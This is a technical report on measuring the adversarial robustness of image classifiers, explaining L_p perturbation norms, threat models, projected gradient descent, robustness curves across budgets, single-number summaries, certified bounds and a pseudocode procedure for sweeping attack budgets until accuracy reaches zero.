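# Comparing the adversarial robustness of classifiers by sweeping perturbation size across L_p norms, and why attacks are run until accuracy reaches zero

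## Adversarial examples, L_p distances and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong answer. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such inputs. Researchers usually measure an image classifier's robustness by its accuracy when an attacker may change each image by up to a fixed amount. They can measure it more fully by raising this limit step by step until accuracy reaches zero, and by repeating the test with different ways of measuring the size of a change. Plotting accuracy against the limit gives a robustness curve.

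An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns K scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The image x is a point in [0,1]^d, meaning that it consists of d pixel values between 0 and 1, called coordinates. A gray pixel has one coordinate and a color pixel has three, for red, green and blue. Most experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 gray pixels, so d = 784), CIFAR-10 (small color photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 3,072) or ImageNet (larger photographs). MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 10 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

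An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x. The result x + δ is an adversarial example if it stays within [0,1]^d, is close to x and is misclassified. If the classifier already misclassifies x, a perturbation of size zero is enough. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that a classifier with 80% accuracy therefore needs no attack on a fifth of its images.

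Random guessing among K equally frequent classes is right 1/K of the time. This chance level is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A trained classifier's accuracy under attack can fall below chance because its answer depends on the image, and an attacker can keep altering the image until the answer is wrong. A random guesser ignores the image, so altering it can't lower the guesser's average score. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even on tasks where models are more accurate than people, an attacker can often reduce the models' accuracy to the level of random guessing, far below that of even the least informed person.

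### Four measures of size

"Close to x" needs a definition, and researchers commonly use four:

- L0 counts the coordinates that changed, that is, those with δ_i ≠ 0.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes: Σ|δ_i|.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: √(Σδ_i²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change: max|δ_i|.

L1 and L2 are cases of the p-norm, (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), and L-infinity is its limit as p grows. L0, the number of nonzero changes, is not strictly a norm because doubling every change leaves the count the same, but the literature groups it with the L_p norms.

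*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) includes a toy problem with four-pixel square images, each showing a vertical or horizontal bright line. In one vertical image, both left pixels are 1.05 (slightly above the usual range) and both right pixels are 0.05. A linear classifier labels every image correctly by summing the pixels, because vertical images total 2.2 and horizontal ones 1.8. Its label flips at a total of 2.0, which an attacker can reach by subtracting 0.05 from every pixel or 0.2 from a single pixel. A second, quadratic classifier responds to the direction of the line. Its smallest label-flipping perturbation in L2 is far more visible, subtracting 0.5 from one bright pixel and adding 0.5 to the diagonally opposite dark pixel.

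| Measure | −0.05 on all four pixels | −0.2 on one pixel | −0.5 on one pixel, +0.5 on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| L-infinity | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the first column, the L2 size is √(4 × 0.05²) = √0.01 = 0.1. The two perturbations that fool the linear classifier are the same size in L1, but the second is four times as large as the first in L-infinity and a quarter as large in L0. The perturbation in the last column changes the picture most but ranks second in L0.

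The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. An L0 budget permits a few changes of any size. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a November 2026 paper on such attacks, stresses that changing even one pixel is not a small change, since the pixel can go from black to white in every channel. An L-infinity budget lets every coordinate change, but none by more than ε. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

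L1 and L2 budgets fall in between. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the budgets at which AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of four attacks, evaluates CIFAR-10 models: 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. The L1 budget is enough to turn four black pixels white (twelve coordinates, each moving by 1) or to shift all 3,072 coordinates by about 1/255, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image. The L2 budget allows one coordinate to move by half its range, or all of them by a little over two levels. The L-infinity budget allows all of them to move by eight levels at once.

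An L1 budget thus limits the total change but not how it is distributed across coordinates. L1 attacks tend to concentrate the change on a few coordinates. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether this concentration is necessary by keeping the L1 budget and also capping the change to any one coordinate. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and data set, all using ordinarily trained models, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The attacks mostly found more spread-out perturbations that worked nearly as well. Results for adversarially trained models were less uniform.

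A value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm is known. Fawzi and colleagues recall that the L2 size of a perturbation is at least its L-infinity size and at most √d times that size, where d is the number of input coordinates. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. Turning a single black pixel white has an L2 size of √3, or 1.73, and shifting every coordinate by 8/255 has an L2 size of 1.74. The two perturbations are nearly equal in L2, but the first is about 32 times larger in L-infinity.

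### Units

Published budgets are hard to compare even within one norm because they can be on different scales. An 8-bit image stores each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the [0,1] scale, so budgets of 8, 8/255 and 0.031 are the same apart from rounding. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses 0.031, given as 8/256. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses ε = 8 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 for MNIST, but the MNIST budget is on the [0,1] scale and is nearly ten times as large. A model's preprocessing can add another scale. A demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses ε = 0.007, which equals one brightness level after the network GoogLeNet converts its input.

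L2 budgets are harder to compare, because some papers report a total and others an average. The AutoAttack budget of 0.5 is a total. Athalye and colleagues report L2 as a root-mean-square distortion normalized by the number of pixels, with budgets such as 0.005. If 0.005 were a total, an attacker could change one coordinate by little more than one brightness level and nothing else. Dividing a total by √d gives the root mean square per coordinate, so 0.5 on CIFAR-10 becomes 0.009. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox for running attacks, also offers mean squared distance, which is 0.00008 for the same perturbation.

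L0 distance can count either changed pixels or changed input features. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three color channels changes, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses the same rule. Other attacks, including *σ-zero* (2024), count input features, so each channel of a color image counts separately. A budget of 20 pixels can therefore allow changes to up to 60 features.

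### Threat models

The norm and the budget are part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense's robustness can't be tested without one. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's memory or alter an image until it really shows something else, and no classifier withstands that. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute a defense's claimed robustness. If the designers claim robustness to L2 perturbations up to 1.5, an adversarial example that is small in L-infinity but exceeds 1.5 in L2 may be informative, but it does not refute their claim. A robustness curve covers a family of threat models that differ only in the budget ε.

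An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). Untargeted attacks are easier to carry out and harder to defend against, because the defender must rule out every wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues use untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but targeted ones on ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are similar and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman shows little about robustness. Targeting can also be a way to search for errors of any kind, as when Scionis and colleagues target each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn and accept any wrong answer they find.

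An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access to the full model, including its weights and gradients, to black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers. Sound evaluations assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows its design. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the model, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers under the same limits, but the reverse does not hold.

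An attacker's capability is the set of changes they are allowed to make. The L_p balls used here (all points within ε of x) are a simplification, and Carlini and colleagues call the resulting threat model highly limited. In malware detection, for example, an attacker can rewrite as much of a program as they like, provided it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues still defend L_p limits as precise enough for principled work, and say that a model that fails under them will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

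### The loss gradient and projected gradient descent

White-box attacks use the gradient of the loss to find adversarial examples, because random perturbations rarely work in high dimensions. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an image x whose true class is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image to change the image so that the loss rises. This gradient has one entry per coordinate of the image, and the attacker brightens the coordinate if its entry is positive and darkens it if the entry is negative.

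Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack for L-infinity budgets, the fast gradient sign method, which computes x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. To explain why such small changes do so much harm, they start from a linear model. If its n weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. In the four-pixel example, each weight of Fawzi's linear classifier is 1/2, so a shift of 0.05 per pixel moves its score by 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1, exactly the margin by which it had classified the image correctly. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the one-step attack gave a simple linear (softmax) classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

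A deep network is only roughly linear, and the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the L-infinity version of Mądry and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within ε of the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xₜ.
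3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: reset any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keep everything within [0,1].
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then check whether the classifier errs.

Under the L∞ norm, the projected gradient descent update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. For example, suppose a coordinate has value 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8, α = 2 and a random start at 103. If the gradient there stays positive, the coordinate moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays at 108 until the gradient changes sign. The method is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because it is equivalent to descent on the negative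 loss. Other norms need a different step and projection.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, since the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per data set and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the gradients are useful for finding adversarial examples, which some defenses prevent.

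Adversarial training uses attacked images as training data. PGD perturbs each training image within the budget, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The aim is to find weights θ that minimize the average, over the training images, of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause.

A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way, with ε = 8, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack at the same budget, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so it is at most 45.8%, and a better attack might show that it is lower.

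## Accuracy as a function of perturbation size

The limit of 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues concerns a single point on its robustness curve, the one at a budget of 8. The whole curve follows from one number per image, the minimum adversarial distance. For an image x with true class y, this is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong:

d_p(x, y) = min { ‖δ‖_p : x + δ lies in [0,1]^d and f(x + δ) ≠ y }

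Here f(x + δ) is the predicted class, and p specifies the norm. An image the classifier already gets wrong has distance zero. If the perturbed image lies exactly on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, two classes tie, and the tie is usually counted as an error.

The classifier withstands every perturbation of x within a budget ε exactly when d_p(x, y) is greater than ε. Robust accuracy at ε, written ρ(ε), is therefore the share of test images whose distance is greater than ε. The cumulative distribution of the distances, F(ε), is the share whose distance is at most ε, so ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε).

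Some papers plot F instead. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) used a version of F for L-infinity, called adversarial frequency. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) defined the robustness curve as the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error, so its curves rise where an accuracy curve falls. Scionis and colleagues plot accuracy, as this report does.

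Definitions also differ in how they treat images that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation. Bastani and colleagues measure the distance to any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right, so a misclassified image can have a large distance. Göpfert and colleagues call the resulting plot a margin curve and distinguish it from the robustness curve. A margin curve starts at zero error for every classifier, however inaccurate, so it doesn't show ordinary accuracy.

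### A curve from ten distances

Suppose the ten images in a test set have minimum adversarial distances in L-infinity of 0, 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 20, measured in brightness levels of 1/255. The accuracy at each perturbation size is the fraction of images whose distance is greater than that size.

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Images with a larger distance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 up to 1 | 8 | 80% |
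| 1 up to 3 | 7 | 70% |
| 3 up to 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 4 up to 6 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 up to 7 | 4 | 40% |
| 7 up to 9 | 3 | 30% |
| 9 up to 12 | 2 | 20% |
| 12 up to 20 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 and above | 0 | 0% |

Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end. The curve drops by ten percentage points at each image's distance. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each drop is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the curve looks smooth. It is steeper where more images have similar distances.

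The curve ρ(ε) can never rise as the budget ε grows. If ε₁ < ε₂, every point within ε₁ of an image is also within ε₂ of it, so a classifier that is right everywhere in the larger ball is also right everywhere in the smaller one. The images that survive ε₂ are therefore a subset of those that survive ε₁, and ρ(ε₂) ≤ ρ(ε₁). This holds for any classifier, in every norm, and for L0 as well. Accuracy measured with an attack can rise with the budget, but only if the attack misses an error at the larger budget that it found at the smaller one. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a larger budget always raises the attack's success rate.

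At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change the images, so the curve gives the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, which is 80% in the example. The curve reaches zero at the largest distance in the test set, here 20/255, so a single unusually robust image can determine this endpoint. If nine images had the distances above and the tenth had a distance of 100/255, accuracy would stay at 10% until ε = 100/255.

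The distance from a test image to the nearest misclassified image is finite only if the classifier gives some permitted image a label other than the correct one. A classifier that always predicts "cat" classifies every picture of a cat correctly, whatever the attacker does, so its accuracy stays at the share of cats in the test set for every perturbation size. If a classifier gives at least two different labels in [0,1]^d, every distance is finite and the true accuracy curve reaches zero.

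### Exact distances for a linear classifier

A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from a weight vector w and an offset b. It predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. An attacker who wants to change the prediction must bring the score to zero, so the perturbation has to satisfy |w·δ| ≥ |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

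|w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm in this formula is the dual norm of the p-norm. The dual of L-infinity is L1, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. Combining the two inequalities gives ‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q. Some perturbation always attains this value, so for a correctly classified input the minimum adversarial distance is exactly

d_p = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

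In this example, w = (2, 1, 1) and the input has a score of 0.8. In the last column of the table, every coordinate must also stay between 0 and 1, for the input x = (0.1, 0.5, 0.6) with b = −0.5.

| Measure | Dual norm of w | Distance without limits | A smallest perturbation | Distance with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 0.8/4 = 0.2 | (−0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 0.3 |
| L2 | √6 ≈ 2.449 | 0.8/√6 ≈ 0.327 | (−0.267, −0.133, −0.133) | 0.436 |
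| L1 | 2 | 0.8/2 = 0.4 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.7 |
| L0 | none | 1 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 2 |

Under L-infinity, the best attack moves every coordinate by the same amount. Under L2, it moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, and under L1, it changes only the coordinate with the largest weight. L0 has no dual, but if the coordinates have no limits, a large enough change to any coordinate with a nonzero weight flips the prediction, so the L0 distance is 1.

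The limits matter here because the most heavily weighted coordinate starts at 0.1 and can fall by only 0.1. That lowers the score by 0.2, so the other two coordinates must lower it by the remaining 0.6. The smallest perturbation in both L-infinity and L2 lowers each of them by 0.3. In L1, any split of the 0.6 between them gives a perturbation of the same size. For L0, the attacker ranks the coordinates by how far each can lower the score within its limits (0.6, 0.5 and 0.2) and changes them in that order until the total reaches 0.8, which requires changing two coordinates.

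Ignoring the limits and then resetting any coordinate that breaks them does not give the right answer. In L-infinity, lowering every coordinate by 0.2 and resetting the first to 0 leaves a score of 0.2 and an unchanged prediction. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) computes the nearest point that is both on the boundary and within the limits, which takes little more computation than sorting the coordinates. Such a point does not always exist. If b were 0.1 instead of −0.5, no input with coordinates between 0 and 1 could have a score below 0.1, and the classifier would give them all the same label.

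### When curves in different norms have the same shape

The distance is |w·x + b|, which depends on the input, divided by ‖w‖_q, which depends on the norm. Without limits on the coordinates, the L1 distance in the example is twice the L-infinity distance for every correctly classified input, because 4/2 = 2. Misclassified inputs have distance zero in every norm. The L1 curve is therefore the L-infinity curve stretched to twice its width, and the L2 curve is the L-infinity curve stretched by a factor of 4/√6, or about 1.63.

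Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove this for every pair of norms with p between 1 and infinity, extending an earlier result of Göpfert and colleagues for L1, L2 and L-infinity. In terms of accuracy, their theorem is

ρ_{p₁}(ε) = ρ_{p₂}(cε), with c = ‖w‖_{q₁} / ‖w‖_{q₂}

The stretching factor depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weights. If only one weight is nonzero, all the dual norms are equal and the curves coincide. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image have equal weight, the L2 curve is about 55 times as wide as the L-infinity curve, and the L1 curve is 3,072 times as wide.

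The theorem assumes two classes, a linear classifier and no limits on the coordinates. With the limits in the example, the L1 distance is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times the L-infinity distance, and this ratio varies between inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover L0. Without limits, every correctly classified input has an L0 distance of 1, so the L0 curve drops from clean accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of 1, whatever the other curves look like. The result also doesn't hold in general for more than two classes, because the boundary between each pair of classes has its own weight vector and stretching factor.

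A deep network has no single w. Croce and Hein approximate the distance to the boundary between the true class c and another class l by

|f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖_q

The difference of gradients replaces w, and it changes with x. The gradient may be concentrated on a few pixels for one image and spread over thousands for another, so no common factor converts L-infinity distances into L1 distances. The approximation also holds only near x. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero) are exactly linear within small regions, but the nearest misclassified input may lie several regions away.

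Göpfert and colleagues show how much the shapes of accuracy curves can differ between norms, using a classifier with two inputs whose boundary is the parabola x₂ = x₁². They place all the data at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from the boundary, so the L2 curve drops from full accuracy to zero at ε = 1. Where the boundary is horizontal, the L1 and L-infinity distances are also 1, but where it runs diagonally, the L1 distance can be √2 and the L-infinity distance 1/√2. The L1 and L-infinity curves therefore fall gradually over a range of ε.

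Risse and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of the same CIFAR-10 networks looked similar in L-infinity and L2, although the order of the networks at a given budget still depended on the norm. For any classifier, the L-infinity curve is never above the L2 curve at the same numerical ε, and the L2 curve is never above the L1 curve, because a perturbation's L-infinity size is at most its L2 size, which is at most its L1 size.

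### Single-number summaries

Papers often reduce the curve to one number, most commonly robust accuracy at a fixed budget. Risse and colleagues surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 gave results for only one budget. For the ten images above, accuracy at 8/255 is 30%. It would be 30% whether the three images still classified correctly had distances of 9 or 200, and whether the other seven had distances of 0 or 8.

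Accuracy at a single perturbation size can overstate a classifier's robustness. Risse and colleagues found that the accuracy curve of an MNIST network trained to withstand L-infinity perturbations of 0.1 changes slope at about 0.1. They suggest that the training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the perturbation size used for testing, which raises the reported accuracy without making the network much more robust to larger perturbations.

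The median distance is the perturbation size at which half the images are misclassified, 5/255 in the example. It shows how large a perturbation a typical image withstands, but not how the other distances are spread. If clean accuracy is below 50%, the median is zero, however robust the classifier is on the images it gets right without a perturbation.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) reports both numbers for eight CIFAR-10 models. Four of the models appear below, with distances on the [0,1] scale, where 8/255 is about 0.031. The attack is the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original image.

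| Defense | Clean accuracy | Median L-infinity distance | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (training with provable bounds) | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.3% |
| RSE (random noise inside the network, averaged predictions) | 86.1% | 0.018 | 23.5% |
| ADP (several networks trained to differ) | 94.1% | 0.008 | 12.2% |
| JPEG (image compression before classification) | 80.9% | 0.008 | 3.2% |

RSE has the larger median but Convex has the higher accuracy at 8/255, so their measured curves must cross. ADP and JPEG have the same median to three decimal places, but ADP's accuracy at 8/255 is almost four times JPEG's.

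The area under the curve depends on accuracy at every budget. It equals the mean minimum distance, because each of the N images adds 1/N to the height of the curve from 0 to its minimum distance d, and so adds d/N to the area. For the ten images, the area is 62/10 = 6.2, in units of 1/255. Like any mean, it is sensitive to outliers. Raising the largest distance from 20 to 70 increases the area to 11.2, although accuracy is unchanged at every budget below 20/255. Two classifiers with the same area can also differ in accuracy at a given budget. If all ten distances were 6.2, the area would be the same as if five were 0 and five were 12.4, but accuracy at 5/255 would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

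*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses the area under the curve to compare attacks on the same model, and cautions that areas from different models are not directly comparable because clean accuracy differs. Scionis and colleagues do compare models by area, after integrating all the curves up to the same perturbation budget. They note that the area still does not show whether a model is more robust to small perturbations than to large ones.

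Averages can even favor a useless classifier. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) examines a defense that classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and predicts the most frequent answer. More consistent answers allow the method to guarantee its prediction within a larger L2 radius. Researchers had been ranking such classifiers by their average radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero.

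Sun and colleagues compared a classifier that always predicts the same class with one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input. On a test set split evenly between two classes, the constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs. Yet with 50 noisy copies per input, its average radius is 0.565, against 0.544 for the other classifier. The constant classifier falls behind at 100 copies (0.750 against 0.756), but leads again at 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and stays ahead after that. Its average grows without limit as the number of copies increases, because no perturbation can change its answer. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of the classifier's accuracy on noisy copies, which preserves the difference between easy and hard inputs.

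Bastani and colleagues use two numbers together: the share of images with a distance of at most ε, and the mean distance among those images, which they call adversarial severity. For the ten images at ε = 8/255, the share is 70% and the severity is 3/255. Together, the numbers distinguish a classifier that fails often, but only at perturbations close to ε, from one that fails rarely, but at very small perturbations. Neither number depends on how far the remaining images' distances exceed ε.

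### Upper and lower bounds on the curve

Researchers usually cannot compute the true curve of a large network, so they bound it from both sides. Finding the exact minimum distance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verification programs therefore either approximate the answer or use much more computation to find it exactly.

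If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 10, the minimum distance is at most 10. It may be much smaller, and Croce and Hein found that attacks sometimes drastically overestimate it. At a given perturbation budget, an overestimate can make a vulnerable image count as correctly classified, but never the reverse, so the measured accuracy curve lies on or above the true one. Running more attacks can only lower the measured curve or leave it unchanged, provided the evaluator keeps the smallest perturbation found for each image. Risse and colleagues plot error instead of accuracy, so they describe their attacks as bounding the curve from below.

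A certified method proves that no perturbation within some radius r changes a correct prediction, so the minimum distance is at least r. Counting an image as correct only within its certified radius therefore gives a curve on or below the true one. Suppose the image with a true distance of 6/255 in the example has an attack distance of 10/255 and a certified radius of 2/255, and both methods are exact on the other nine images. The attack then overestimates accuracy at 8/255 (40% instead of 30%), and the certificate underestimates it at 4/255 (40% instead of 50%).

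The gap between the bounds is often wide. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of robust models, notes that certified methods often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for models whose training did not involve certification. A certified curve can also reach zero for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In the standard setup that Sun and colleagues describe, with 100,000 noisy copies per input, the largest radius the method can certify is about 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Beyond that radius, certified accuracy is zero even for a constant classifier, which has no adversarial examples on the images it gets right.

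Only a proof gives a valid lower bound. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) discusses an earlier method that estimated a lower bound on the minimum distance without proving it. The estimate often exceeded the distance of an adversarial example that an attack had already found, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Carlini and colleagues stress that even a correct proof covers only the images it was computed for, not the new images a deployed classifier will face.

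We can be certain that one classifier is more robust than another at a given perturbation size only if its certified accuracy, a lower bound, exceeds the other's accuracy under attack, an upper bound. Comparing two attack curves gives weaker evidence. Scionis and colleagues rejected one CIFAR-10 model after 4,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image, because its L-infinity curve was already below that of a second model tested with 12,000, and more queries could only lower it further. This settles the order under their set of attacks, but a new attack that works better on the second model could still reverse it.

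## How the sweep is computed under each norm

Researchers trace a robustness curve by running a fixed-budget attack at many budgets, searching for the smallest successful budget on each image, or running a minimum-norm attack once per image. All three methods give an upper bound on the true curve, but they require different amounts of computation, usually measured in queries per image. One step of a gradient attack normally takes two queries, a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient.

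### Three procedures and their costs

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD searches for an error within one given ε, so each run over the test set gives one point on the curve. Running 100 steps at each of 20 budgets takes up to 4,000 queries per image, or fewer if the evaluator skips images that the attack has already broken at a smaller budget. The evaluator has to interpolate between the chosen budgets.

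The step size must grow with the budget. Twenty steps of 1/255 move a coordinate by at most 20/255, so an attack with those settings cannot use all of a 64/255 budget. Dong and colleagues set each step of the basic iterative method to 0.15ε and take 20 steps, enough to travel 3ε.

The second procedure searches for a separate ε for each image. For the one-step fast gradient sign method, Dong and colleagues use a line search, which tries one ε after another, and then a binary search, which repeatedly halves the interval between an ε where the attack failed and one where it succeeded. For the basic iterative method, they use a binary search with 20 steps at each ε.

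Cinà and colleagues begin at a budget of 1/255 in L-infinity, 1 in L2, 10 in L1 or 100 in L0. They double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success until they have seen both a failure and a success, and then switch to binary search. They allow ten runs and 2,000 queries in total, or about 100 steps per run. Suppose an image's minimum distance is 10.3/255 and the attack succeeds whenever the budget is at least that large. In units of 1/255, the attack fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8, succeeds at 16 and 12, fails at 10, succeeds at 11 and 10.5, and fails at 10.25. The search therefore reports 10.5/255.

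The third procedure, a minimum-norm attack, searches directly for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. After sorting the resulting distances, the evaluator can read off the accuracy at any budget without running the attack again.

| Procedure | Example | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget attack on a grid | 20 budgets, 100 steps each | up to 4,000 | Accuracy at 20 budgets |
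| Search on ε for each image | 10 runs, 100 steps each | 2,000 | One distance per image, as precise as the search |
| Minimum-norm attack | 1 run, 1,000 steps | 2,000 | One distance per image |

### One complete sweep

The following procedure combines both kinds of attack under one norm p. For each image i, it stores only best[i], the size of the smallest perturbation that has fooled the classifier so far.

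```
for every test image x_i with true class y_i:
    best[i] = 0 if f(x_i) ≠ y_i, otherwise infinity

RECORD(i, x'):
    if x' is in [0,1]^d and f(x') ≠ y_i:
        best[i] = min(best[i], size of x' − x_i in norm p)

# 1. Minimum-norm attacks
for each minimum-norm attack A and each i with best[i] > 0:
    run A on x_i and call RECORD on every point it visits

# 2. Fixed-budget attacks, doubling the budget
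for ε = ε_start, 2·ε_start, 4·ε_start, ..., ε_max:
    for each fixed-budget attack B and each i with best[i] > ε:
        run B on x_i with budget ε and call RECORD on every point
    stop if best[i] ≤ ε for every i

# 3. More budgets where the curve is steep
while accuracy drops by more than 5 points between two
      neighboring budgets a < b, and b − a > resolution:
    repeat the inner loop of step 2 at ε = (a + b)/2

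# 4. The curve
accuracy(ε) = share of images with best[i] > ε
```

The upper end, ε_max, should be large enough to turn any image into any other. That is 1 in L-infinity, √d in L2, and d in L1 and L0, which for CIFAR-10 gives 1, about 55, 3,072 and 3,072. Doubling the budget at each step covers this range with few budgets. Starting from 1/255 in L-infinity, the sweep reaches the maximum at the ninth budget, or stops earlier if accuracy reaches zero.

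A minimum-norm attack can also help choose the grid by showing the distances at which images fail. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so to draw its curve, Scionis and colleagues used nine percentiles of the distances that their own attacks had found on each model, plus the standard reference budget. They joined the ten results with straight lines.

An evaluator who uses more than one attack must combine the results image by image, keeping the minimum for each image, before averaging over the images. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on half the images, but on opposite halves. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, and so does the average of the two, but robust accuracy is zero because every image has a known adversarial example. The same rule applies to repeated runs of one attack from different random starts.

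A success at a small budget also has to count at every larger one. PGD may fool the classifier on an image at 4/255 but fail at 8/255, where it takes larger steps from a different starting point. The adversarial example found at 4/255 is still within the larger budget, so the image counts as an error at both. Storing best[i] ensures this, so the final accuracy curve can't rise. To check whether a larger budget always raises an attack's success rate, an evaluator has to look at the separate runs before this correction.

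### Steps and projections for each norm

Gradient attacks alternate between a step that raises the loss and a projection that returns the perturbation to the allowed region. The best step direction depends on the norm, for the same reason the best attack on a linear classifier does. In L-infinity, the attack steps along the sign of the gradient, as in PGD, and clips each coordinate separately.

In L2, the attack moves along the gradient itself, divided by its length:

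x′ = x + α · g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient and α is the step size. Dividing g by its length keeps the step from becoming tiny where the gradient is small. If the total perturbation δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂. With ε = 0.5, a perturbation of (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4). The attack then clips the image to [0,1], which can shorten the perturbation but never lengthen it.

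Under the L1 norm, the steepest step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient. Changing one coordinate at a time is slow, and a coordinate can't move past 0 or 1, so practical attacks change several coordinates per step. The L1 version of Auto-PGD, part of AutoAttack, takes sign steps on a sparse subset of coordinates and uses the sparsity of the perturbation to decide when to adjust its settings.

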